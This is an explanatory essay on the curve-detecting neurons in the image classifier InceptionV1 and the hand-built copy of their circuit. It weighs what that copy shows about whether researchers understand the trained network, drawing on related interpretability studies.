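# Handwritten curve circuits: rebuilding neurons by hand to test whether a neural network is understood

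## What are curve detectors, and why rebuild them by hand?

A neural network learns from examples, through a training process that adjusts millions of numbers until most of its answers are right. People choose the examples and the network's layout, but nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure from the numbers. One of its best-studied cases is a set of ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) explained how those neurons use simpler ones to detect curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand, following that explanation, and compared it with the trained network. On drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, the handwritten network, which they called an "artificial artificial neural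 network", roughly matches the trained one. How much this match proves depends on what the original neurons do and what sceptics doubted about them.

### InceptionV1 and its parts

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, the 22-layer network that later work calls InceptionV1. It set the state of the art in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising what photographs show. The network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. About a hundred of these are kinds of dog, which explains much of what people find inside it. The network is now old and small. According to Distill, the online journal that published the curve research, it has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

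Each neuron does very little. It takes the outputs x of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The cut-off at zero is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and a neuron "fires" when its total is above zero. InceptionV1 is also a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A single curve detector therefore responds to its curve anywhere in the image, and its output is a map of where those curves are.

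Most neurons in the first layer either detect colour contrasts or act as Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge at one particular angle. Hardly anyone disputes this. Researchers describe the deeper layers in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Some neurons are hard to describe simply. Neuron 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) concluded that the three have no subtle property in common, and they call such neurons polysemantic.

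### What the ten neurons respond to

The curve detectors sit in a layer called mixed3b, or 3b for short, a few layers after the input pixels. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, though they tolerate a wide range of radii. Each fires most at one orientation, and fires less and less as the curve rotates away from it. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference, though the neurons fire slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. They also fire slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, which nobody has fully explained.

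Training rewarded the network only for naming the right category, not for detecting curves. Yet Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, though they called this evidence anecdotal. More recently, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reported curve detectors in a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture but builds them from line detectors much as InceptionV1 does. So curve detectors are probably not an accident of one old network.

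The most detailed evidence about behaviour comes from the same group's 2020 study, much of which is about a single neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in layer 3b). The group first tested it on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, where it fires in 11% of cases. Its average total before the cut-off is about −200, and responses become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. To find out what kinds of image produce each level of response, Nick Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation. He used four labels: a curve in the neuron's orientation, an imperfect curve (for example, one that is too flat or broken by an angle), a curve more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation, and no curve. Images with different labels mostly had different levels of activation, with clear curves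 at the strong end.

The group acknowledged that strong responses are so rare that they are invisible in a plot of how often each activation level occurs. When they weighted the images by frequency, most of what Cammarata had labelled as curves fell in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. For that reason they gave no precision-recall curve, the usual summary of a detector's false alarms and misses. Instead, they calculated expected activation by multiplying each activation level by its probability, then measured how much each type of image contributed to the total. This is arguably closer to what the later layers receive. Curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the total.

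The group attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. There is some evidence for this. When they traced which parts of the supposedly curveless images had driven the neuron, they found faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had found faint curves hard to judge because looking at so many curves left afterimages. Still, one author did all the labelling, and 45% is a lot to explain in this way, so the photographs alone are decent but not conclusive evidence.

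Drawn curves give a cleaner test, since the experimenter knows the exact orientation and radius of each. The best of them excite 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Angles excite the neuron less than curves do, and mostly when one arm lies along the tangent of the curve it responds to. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded off the corner. Straight edges partially excite the neuron within a narrow band of orientations, which makes sense if a straight edge is seen as a curve of infinite radius.

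The detectors' responses to the same drawings shift by several standard deviations when orientation or curvature changes by an amount a person can barely see, and the group called the detectors fragile and non-robust. They had varied only those two properties, and suspected that some other changes to the pixels would be worse. They saw the same problem in other families of neurons, as early as the second layer. "Detects curves" therefore describes the neuron's behavior over many images more reliably than its response to any single image.

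The ten neurons also do not cover the circle of orientations evenly. They leave two wide gaps on one side and smaller ones on the opposite side. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to two different orientations, help fill these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the rest with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activity as many features, with only a few active at once. This revealed several curve features at orientations for which no neuron exists. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, recovered all the orientations as one continuous structure in the network's activity. They regard both the neurons and Gorton's features as fractured views of that structure. These results do not overturn the finding about 3b:379, but they raise the question of whether a single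 neuron is the natural thing to describe or copy.

### The dispute over meaningful neurons

The group expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months, because researchers disagreed about whether neurons track anything a person could name. Many papers had reported neurons for eyes, heads or cars. Other researchers suspected that these interpretations were mistaken, or that the neurons did not matter much.

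A well-known example is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford and colleagues found in a language model trained on Amazon reviews. Its activity seemed to track whether a review was favourable. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) deleted this neuron and trained a sentiment classifier on the remaining ones. Accuracy on a standard set of film reviews rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%. The sentiment neuron alone reached 88.52%, and 100 randomly selected neurons usually did better than that.

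Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran a broader test on three image classifiers. For each neuron they took its average response to its favourite class, μ_max, and its average response to all other classes, μ_rest, and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

which is 0 for a neuron that treats all classes alike and 1 for a neuron that fires for a single class. Then they silenced neurons and measured the damage. Selective neurons turned out to be no more important than the others, and in one of the networks they were if anything less so (a correlation of −0.43). Methods that analyse highly selective single neurons, the authors warned, "may be misleading". Leavitt and Morcos later penalised class selectivity during training. Networks do not need it, according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*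 (2020), which treats this as a warning against the intuitive appeal of single neurons in general.

That last step is weakly supported for curves. A curve is a feature, not a class, and Morcos and colleagues said they had not measured selectivity for features.

Another doubt was whether networks rely much on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When choosing between the two, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while GoogLeNet chose the texture 68.8% of the time. If networks recognise things by texture, one would not expect shape detectors to be very important to them.

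This objection is now weaker. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, pointed out that the borrowed textures included bits of outline and also filled the background, and that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. They instead removed one cue at a time. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the image into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Curves are local shape, so the result fits the evidence for curve detectors fairly well, although the comparison did not include InceptionV1.

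*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) raises a worry that is harder to dismiss. It showed that standard datasets contain many patterns that predict the right label very well but are brittle and meaningless to humans. A network that relies on such patterns could contain neurons that look meaningful but respond partly to something else. The fragility of 3b:379 fits this possibility well.

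The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things. Donnelly and Roegiest, like Morcos and colleagues, tested how much worse a system performs without a given neuron. The curve study examined what makes a neuron fire. A neuron can detect curves very well and still be dispensable if neighbouring neurons carry the same information.

Curve detectors were a good test case for whether individual neurons can be understood. They fall between edge detectors, which everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which many people doubt. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels.

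### Seven arguments, and what the handwritten circuit was for

Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Feature visualisation. Adjust the pixels of an image so that the neuron fires as strongly as possible, and a curve appears. Everything in the resulting image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the link is causal.
2. Dataset examples. The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most reliably contain curves in the expected orientation, and moderate responses go with less perfect ones.
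3. Synthetic examples. Drawn curves excite the neurons as expected, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly.
4. Joint tuning. Rotate a photograph that excites one detector, and its response fades while that of the next detector rises.
5. Feature implementation. The weights leading into the neurons amount to a readable procedure for finding curves.
6. Feature use. The later neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, where one would want to know about curves.
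7. Handwritten circuits. A person who sets all the weights by hand, from an understanding of that procedure, gets neurons that behave much like the originals.

They conceded that this evidence does not fully rule out some other, rare stimulus that also makes the neurons fire. They used the standard of neuroscience, where researchers have long used natural images, drawn stimuli and changes of orientation to find out what a cell responds to.

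Anyone can read the connections in an artificial network, whereas neuroscientists can rarely do so for the cells they study. This access gives the arguments from weights their force, but a person who already expects a curve detector may well see one in a grid of positive and negative numbers. Olah and colleagues admitted that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. An explanation can leave these out without anyone noticing that it is incomplete.

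In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah asked, "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" He gave two answers. One is to edit a circuit and see whether the network changes as predicted. When his group removed a neuron that detects a head and neck facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. The other is what Olah called a clean-room reimplementation, a software industry term for a program written from a description of another program without copying its code. For the reimplementation, a short Python script set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors.

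Editing a trained network tests one connection or one neuron at a time and leaves the rest in place, including anything the researchers have failed to understand. A handwritten network contains only what they put there. If their account of curve detection had left out something essential, perhaps among the small weights, the handwritten copy should have missed curves that the original detects or fired for the wrong ones.

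## How does the network detect curves, and how was the copy made?

The handwritten network is based on an account of the first five layers of InceptionV1, from the pixels to the ten curve detectors in layer 3b. Gabor filters combine into "proto-lines", which combine into lines and small early curves, which combine into the full curve detectors. At every stage, a neuron responds to a shape when simpler detectors respond to pieces of it in the right places and at the right angles. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) treats this account as a model case of explaining a system by its parts and their interactions.

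### Reading the weights

Weights in the first layer connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so they can be viewed as small pictures. A deeper weight links two neurons and is hard to interpret without knowing what both respond to. The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, earlier neuron and later neuron. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) pick one earlier and one later neuron, which leaves a two-dimensional grid with one weight for each relative position. They label both neurons with the images that excite them most, much as someone taking apart a compiled program names its variables.

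For the early curve detectors that feed a curve detector in 3b, the grid is 5×5. Let x_φ(p) be the output of the earlier detector for orientation φ at position p. The curve detector for orientation θ then computes

total(p) = b + Σ W_θφ(d) · x_φ(p + d)

where the sum runs over the earlier detectors φ and the 25 offsets d. To explain the circuit is to explain the pattern in W.

These grids are a simplification. InceptionV1 first reduces the earlier layer to a smaller set of "bottleneck" neurons and applies the 5×5 weights to those. The researchers multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU in between. This can mislead. For example, neuron 3b:345 detects the boundaries of objects, and fine texture can either excite or inhibit it, depending on the context. When Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights over two layers, the two effects cancelled and texture seemed to have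 no influence. The researchers also look mostly at the largest weights, because there are too many small ones to inspect.

### From edges to curves

Curve detection starts with the Gabor filters in the first layer. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that these filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. If one filter responds to an edge that is dark on the left, its partner responds to the same edge when it is dark on the right.

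The second layer removes this distinction. Its "complex Gabor" neurons receive positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including both members of a pair. If one filter's total is g, its partner's is −g (leaving aside the constants), and after the cut-off at zero the two add up to

max(0, g) + max(0, −g) = |g|

A complex Gabor therefore responds to an edge at its angle whichever side is dark, and its response depends less on the edge's exact position. Without the cut-off, the two filters would cancel. This layer combines only neurons at the same position in the image, so it cannot yet assemble shapes. Its line-like complex Gabors appear to be the "proto-lines" of the outline.

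The network begins to detect shapes in the third layer, where each neuron has a 3×3 grid of weights for every input. About a quarter of the neurons there are line detectors, which respond more to one long line than to a striped pattern. Others respond to tiny curves, which they detect by combining short edge segments at changing angles. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) describe "concentric curve" neurons, which respond to several nested curves of the same orientation. They believe these neurons help later detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii. "Combed edge" neurons respond to a line with several others sticking out of it. These detectors are still crude. They fire moderately for incomplete shapes, and the curve neurons respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which Cammarata and colleagues call an echo.

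By the fourth layer, 3a, the network has curve detectors that closely resemble the final ones in 3b, except that they still have echoes, which the 3b detectors don't.

The general rule is clearest in the step from layer 3a to layer 3b. *Zoom In* plots the 5×5 grid of weights between an early and a late curve detector of the same orientation. The strong positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. So at each point along its curve, the late detector is excited by an early detector whose smaller curve runs along the tangent. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the early detector fits better. An early detector for the opposite orientation inhibits the late one at every point along the curve.

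This inhibition probably explains why the echoes disappear. An early detector that fires weakly for an upside-down curve would otherwise excite later detectors. But the early detector for upside-down curves fires strongly for the same image, and its negative weights outweigh the echo.

Line detectors feed into curve detectors by the same tangent rule, with positive weights wherever a short line would run along the curve. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a vision transformer in which a curve detector built from line detectors combines with more line detectors to form a detector for upper-half curves in the next layer.

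A curve detector also has to distinguish a single curve from a texture of parallel curves. Cammarata and colleagues think it does this through weak inhibition from lines parallel to the tangent, on either side of the curve. Perpendicular lines slightly excite the detector, and one explanation the researchers offer is that this is a side effect of a shortcut in implementing the check.

### A toy calculation

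The numbers in this example are an illustration and not the authors' weights. Take a detector for an arch, with five positions along it from left to right. The tangents at these positions have angles of 60, 30, 0, −30 and −60 degrees. Suppose the image has one line at each position, and each line contributes

cos(2 × angular error)

to the total, where the error is the difference between the line's angle and the tangent's. The 2 is there because a line looks the same after half a turn. A perfect match contributes 1, an error of 45 degrees contributes 0, and a perpendicular line contributes −1. This stands in for a whole family of line detectors, in which the aligned ones excite and the others inhibit. The constant b is −2.

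| Image | Angles at the five positions | Contributions | Sum | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching arch | 60, 30, 0, −30, −60 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Arc with every angle 30 degrees off | 90, 60, 30, 0, −30 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight horizontal line | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite arc (a cup) | −60, −30, 0, 30, 60 | −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

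The arch and the cup contain the same five angles in a different order. A detector that added up angles without regard to position could not tell them apart, so the spatial pattern of the weights matters.

If every angle is off by δ, the output is max(0, 5 cos(2δ) − 2), which falls smoothly as δ grows and reaches zero at about 33 degrees. A straight line at angle t gives a sum of cos(2t), which is never more than 1, so no straight line can make this detector fire. The trained detectors respond partially to some straight edges. The toy detector would too if its constant were raised from −2 to −0.5. A horizontal line would then produce 0.5, compared with 4.5 for the matching arch.

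The toy leaves out a lot. It has no weights beside the arch, so it gives an arch a score of 3 whether the arch is alone or in a pattern of nested ones. It also gives its lowest score to perpendicular lines, whereas the trained detectors are slightly more active when such lines stick out from a curve.

### One circuit for ten neurons

So far this explains one detector. The other nine need no separate explanation, to the extent that they are rotated copies of it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe the symmetry with the standard mathematical definition of equivariance:

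f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the image, f(x) is the list of ten curve-detector outputs, and g is a rotation. Rotating the image by one step moves each output one place along the list. In a toy example with ten evenly spaced detectors, one step would be 36 degrees. A curve halfway between two neighboring detectors would give each an output of about 2, and as the curve turned further, one output would fall while the other rose.

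The weights have the same symmetry. If T takes each neuron to the next one in its family, then

weight from a to b = weight from T(a) to T(b)

provided that the grid of weights rotates too. Only the relative orientation of the two neurons matters. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that ten early curve detectors feed ten late ones through 5×5 grids. That makes 10 × 10 × 25 = 2,500 weights. With perfect symmetry there are only ten different relative orientations, so ten grids, or 250 weights, determine the rest.

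Across the whole curve circuit, this repetition reduces the number of parameters to understand about fifty-fold, from roughly 50,000 to the equivalent of about 1,000. The tangent rule accounts for much of the pattern in those, so a few sentences can describe a large number of parameters. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function pasted in many places throughout a program and only having to understand it once. Convolution already provides a much larger reduction of the same kind by reusing each detector across the image, whereas a biological visual system needs tens of thousands of shifted copies of each one.

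To illustrate the symmetry, Olah and colleagues chose four curve detectors 90 degrees apart. In each case, the early detector with the same orientation excites the curve detector, and the one with the opposite orientation inhibits it. The pattern of weights rotates with the detector. But they selected these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the other detectors are presumably less tidy.

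They also trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, and forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very low because they did not try to tune it, but it still learned curve detectors in the layer corresponding to 3b. This suggests that the small differences between InceptionV1's own rotated copies are not essential for detecting curves.

Those differences do exist, however. A neuron may be wired slightly differently from the others in its family, or have a small exception, and a person who studied only the template would miss it. Some families, including the curve family, are also missing members. Gorton found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features, so a description based on tidy families probably leaves out some of the neurons involved.

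The continuous structure that Fel and colleagues recovered describes the symmetry more generally. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the contribution of their single curve feature traces a closed loop in the network's activity. They split this loop into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice or more often per turn. The second harmonic repeats every 180 degrees, like the cosine in the toy calculation. They found that families of neurons that wrap around at 180 degrees read from this harmonic.

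### Filling in the weights

Chris Olah made the handwritten network, and Nick Cammarata expanded it for *Curve Circuits*. Olah set the weights without looking at the trained ones, but he was already familiar with the curve neurons. He had noticed in 2018 that they form a family, and he also developed the earliest understanding of how they arise from lines and edges. Cammarata later worked out the details, which included studying the line families.

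To decide what the copy should contain, the researchers first went through the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, labelled them with feature visualisations and grouped them into families. *An Overview of Early Vision* describes this grouping as partly a matter of convenience. The researchers suspect that some families are "real", but have low confidence in others. The curve circuit uses some of the clearer families. According to Rabiza, the researchers then took a blank network and set its weights to reproduce these families and the connections between them.

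Because of the symmetry, a small Python program, which Olah described in his talk, can set the 50,000 numbers without anyone typing them in. In principle, such a program needs to go through the orientations and the positions in each grid, and compare the angle of the earlier detector with the tangent at that position. It gives positive weights to aligned detectors and negative weights to opposing ones. The same few lines of code can produce every rotated member of a family, including members missing from InceptionV1.

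The toy calculation uses perfect line angles, which makes writing a working copy look easier than it is. A handwritten curve detector has to work with the output of the handwritten line and early curve detectors, which includes echoes and partial responses, so mistakes in an early layer can add up.

### How closely the copy matches

The researchers gave the handwritten network and InceptionV1 the same drawn curves, with varying radius and orientation, and measured how strongly the detectors fired. *Curve Detectors* plots such measurements for the trained neurons as a heat map, with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other. The active region is roughly a triangle because tightly curved lines excite a neuron over a wider range of orientations than flat ones do. A tighter curve contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. A good copy should fire most at the right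 orientation and respond to a wider range of orientations as the curve tightens.

*Curve Circuits* reports that the handwritten neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations, and Rabiza describes a close resemblance. These are judgements of overall similarity. They support the claim that the copy fires for the right curves at about the right orientations, but are weaker evidence about fine detail, such as the sharp jumps in the trained neurons' responses when a drawing changes by a barely visible amount.

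Rabiza reports that the researchers also used feature visualisation to compare the two networks. This helps because drawn curves test only for what someone thought to draw. If a handwritten neuron responded most strongly to something other than a curve, feature visualisation would probably reveal it.

The trained detectors respond to a curve largely regardless of its colour or texture, but the handwritten ones are known to lack this robustness. This is a substantial omission, since Cammarata and colleagues call detecting curves across a wide variety of natural images a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision. Clean drawings avoid much of that difficulty, so the copy will probably do worse on photographs.

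Some of the missing machinery fairly clearly lies in how the trained network's shape neurons receive information about colour and texture, which becomes more sophisticated from layer to layer. For example, colour-contrast detectors feed into line detectors. A horizontal line detector is excited when the colours above and below the line differ, whatever the hues, and inhibited when the colour changes from left to right. A network that detected only brightness edges would miss a curve between a red area and an equally bright green one.

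*Image Model Interpretability* lists open research problems, including how well curve detectors can be hand-coded and whether they can include colour. The colour-contrast circuit looks like a reasonable place to start. It treats all hues alike and rotates with the line, so a program could probably fill in its weights in much the same way as the weights for shape. Texture may be harder because it involves many patterns and has no single angle or hue to rotate.

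## What does a working copy prove about the original?

The handwritten network could be evidence for four claims: that the algorithm in *Curve Circuits* is enough to detect curves, that InceptionV1's trained weights carry out that same algorithm, that the trained circuit does nothing else important, and that the person who wrote the copy understands the original. The match on drawn curves more or less establishes the first claim, at least for clean drawings. The other three are harder to support because they concern the trained network, and the copy contains no part of it.

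### Why building is a real test

A verbal explanation can be vague without anyone noticing. "Lines assemble into curves", for example, doesn't specify how far a line may stray from the tangent, how strongly an opposing curve should inhibit, or what stops errors from building up over five layers. A program that fills in weights needs a number for each of these, so if the explanation is seriously wrong, the resulting circuit should visibly fail.

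Olah also had little room to force a match. Someone who can choose every weight independently, roughly as training does, can match almost any set of responses. Olah knew how the trained neurons behave, so he could in principle have adjusted his script until the output looked right, but a short program allows only limited adjustment.

The copy also goes through the same stages as InceptionV1. An engineer who only wanted a curve detector could have skipped the line and early-curve families and fitted circles to edge points. That program might have done just as well on drawn curves and revealed nothing about InceptionV1. The shared stages are therefore some evidence that the copy works the same way as the original, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers built these families into the copy after finding them in the trained network. The copy does show that these families,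 wired by the tangent rule, are enough to produce the final detectors.

Companies similarly write clean-room programs from a description of an existing program to avoid copying its code. If the new program works, the description was right about what the old one does, but nobody concludes that the two work alike inside. The description of the curve circuit did cover its internal workings, but the evidence that this part was right comes from reading the trained weights.

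### Taking apart and putting back together

Rabiza is more confident, drawing on the "new mechanists", philosophers of science who hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by finding the parts and activities that produce it. They describe three steps. Decomposition breaks a system into parts or functions, localization assigns each function to a part, and an optional third step, recomposition, puts the results back together as a working model. In the curve work, sorting neurons into families was decomposition, tracing the weights between them was localization, and the handwritten network was recomposition. Rabiza concludes from the match between the handwritten network and the original that the decomposition accurately reflects how the trained circuit is organised.

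A working copy shows that its parts are sufficient to do the job, which doesn't by itself show that the original does the job the same way. Rebuilding the neurons by hand can reveal that the list of parts lacks something necessary, but it is much worse at revealing that the original works differently.

Mechanists also demand completeness. According to Rabiza, the philosopher Carl Craver requires an explanation to specify all the causally relevant parts and operations, without gaps or placeholders. Rabiza treats this mainly as a challenge to calling neural networks mechanisms, since a network is an abstract computation that could run on many kinds of hardware. The reply is that an account of functions that omits physical detail is a "mechanism sketch", which is good enough for most work on explaining AI.

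That seems right about hardware, but it does not justify the gaps in the curve account, because the handling of colour and texture is part of the computation, at the same level of description as lines and curves. Rabiza concedes that complete knowledge of a deep network's parts and organisation is unattainable in practice. If so, it would be reasonable to call an account complete if it omits nothing that matters for a stated purpose.

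*Curve Detectors* claims that the neurons have no meaningful secondary function, a property it calls "purity". The handwritten network cannot support this claim. If 3b:379 also responded to some rare pattern unrelated to curves, a copy containing only the curve-detecting parts would match it on drawn curves just as well.

### Same answers by different routes

Two networks can give the same answers but work differently inside. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 59, where sums start again from 0 after 58, much as hours start again after 12. One network had normal attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each input. The other had constant attention, which gives every input the same weight.

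Both networks learned to place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock then adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, which attention can supply:

cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, and works out the sum from the direction of their midpoint. It needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU neurons. The two algorithms score a candidate answer c as follows:

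Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is normally highest for the correct answer in both cases, but the Pizza has an extra factor that shrinks when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network largely avoids this problem by using several circles that space the numbers differently.

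| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Normal attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetry: how similarly the two inputs affect the scores | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance: how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

If someone had written a Clock by hand and compared its answers with those of the constant-attention network, the two would have matched on all 3,481 possible sums, even though the network uses a different algorithm.

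The curve comparison was better than this, because it measured how strongly neurons fire and not just whether an answer is right. But graded outputs can mislead too. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. On a plot, a 75% match might well look like approximate agreement, so saying that the handwritten curve neurons "approximate" the trained ones does not rule out a rival algorithm.

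Later work disputes that the two networks use different algorithms. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, along with hundreds of new ones. In the first layer after attention, both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza arrange their inputs in the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions capture more than 99% of the variance. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method of recovering a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons favours a set of evenly spaced answers, and the groups together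 single out one answer.

Whether two networks share an algorithm depends partly on how abstractly one describes them. The trained and handwritten curve circuits probably do share one at the level of families and the tangent rule, although their individual weights differ. Both sides in the modular addition dispute relied on evidence from inside the networks, since the answers alone could not have settled it. For curves, I would likewise base the case for a shared algorithm mainly on the pattern in the trained weights.

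### How many explanations fit?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a network can meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They chose networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute even this simple function. For example, "A or B, but not both" gives the same results as "A without B, or B without A".

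The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They tried to interpret each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of about 45,500.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small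 layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Running a subnetwork by itself tests for sufficiency, much like running the handwritten network. If 85 circuits can pass this test in a network with six hidden neurons, passing is weak evidence that the network works the way any one of them does.

XOR has only four possible inputs, while the curve account has to fit graded responses over many radii and orientations, as well as a pattern of weights that repeats across a whole family of neurons. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate, incompatible explanation, but in InceptionV1 there is little doubt about which ten neurons are at issue. They found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, so InceptionV1's early layers, which serve 1,000 categories, may also allow fewer explanations. This is only suggestive, because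 the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

One could also stop asking for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the network. The handwritten circuit could do well by that standard, but adopting it would mean giving up the claim that the copy reveals *the* algorithm in the trained weights.

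### What drawn curves and large weights leave out

A copy that matches the original on drawn curves may not match it on photographs. The copy lacks the trained detectors' robustness to colour and texture. Also, 3b:379 rarely fires on photographs, so matching it there mostly means not firing at things like fur, gravel or lettering. A test in which every picture contains a curve gives little information about whether the copy does this.

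One defence of the drawings is that they isolate how the neurons respond to shape, which is what the account is meant to explain. A copy that gets shape right and colour wrong is incomplete, but its account of shape may still be correct. This defence works only if the trained network handles shape and colour fairly separately. Its colour-contrast detectors feed into its line detectors, so the two are at least partly entangled.

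The many small weights raise a similar issue. Olah and colleagues describe a "long tail of smaller connections" to other features, and say they see no sign in the weights that anything else causes firing. The copy works without reproducing that tail, so the tail is not needed to detect drawn curves, but it may still matter for other images. In a made-up example, 500 weights of 0.02 contribute as much as ten weights of 1 if all their inputs fire together. Someone who inspects weights one at a time, starting with the largest, could easily miss this combined effect.

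### The curve features that the neurons missed

Gorton's study is the clearest evidence that the account of the ten neurons left something out. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five billion samples of activity from InceptionV1's early layers, then tested the curve features they found with the same kind of drawings the original researchers had used. Some features filled gaps in the family, while others closely matched the known neurons, which supports the original account.

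One "double curve" neuron, number 359 in layer 3b, shows where some of the missing information was. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features at different orientations and one remaining double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger, which supports the suspicion.

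Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents examples, not a systematic survey. The method also warrants caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It cites work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Gorton's curve features are more credible than those features because the experimenter controlled the orientation and radius of the drawn curves, but running the same analysis on a randomised InceptionV1 would be a useful check.

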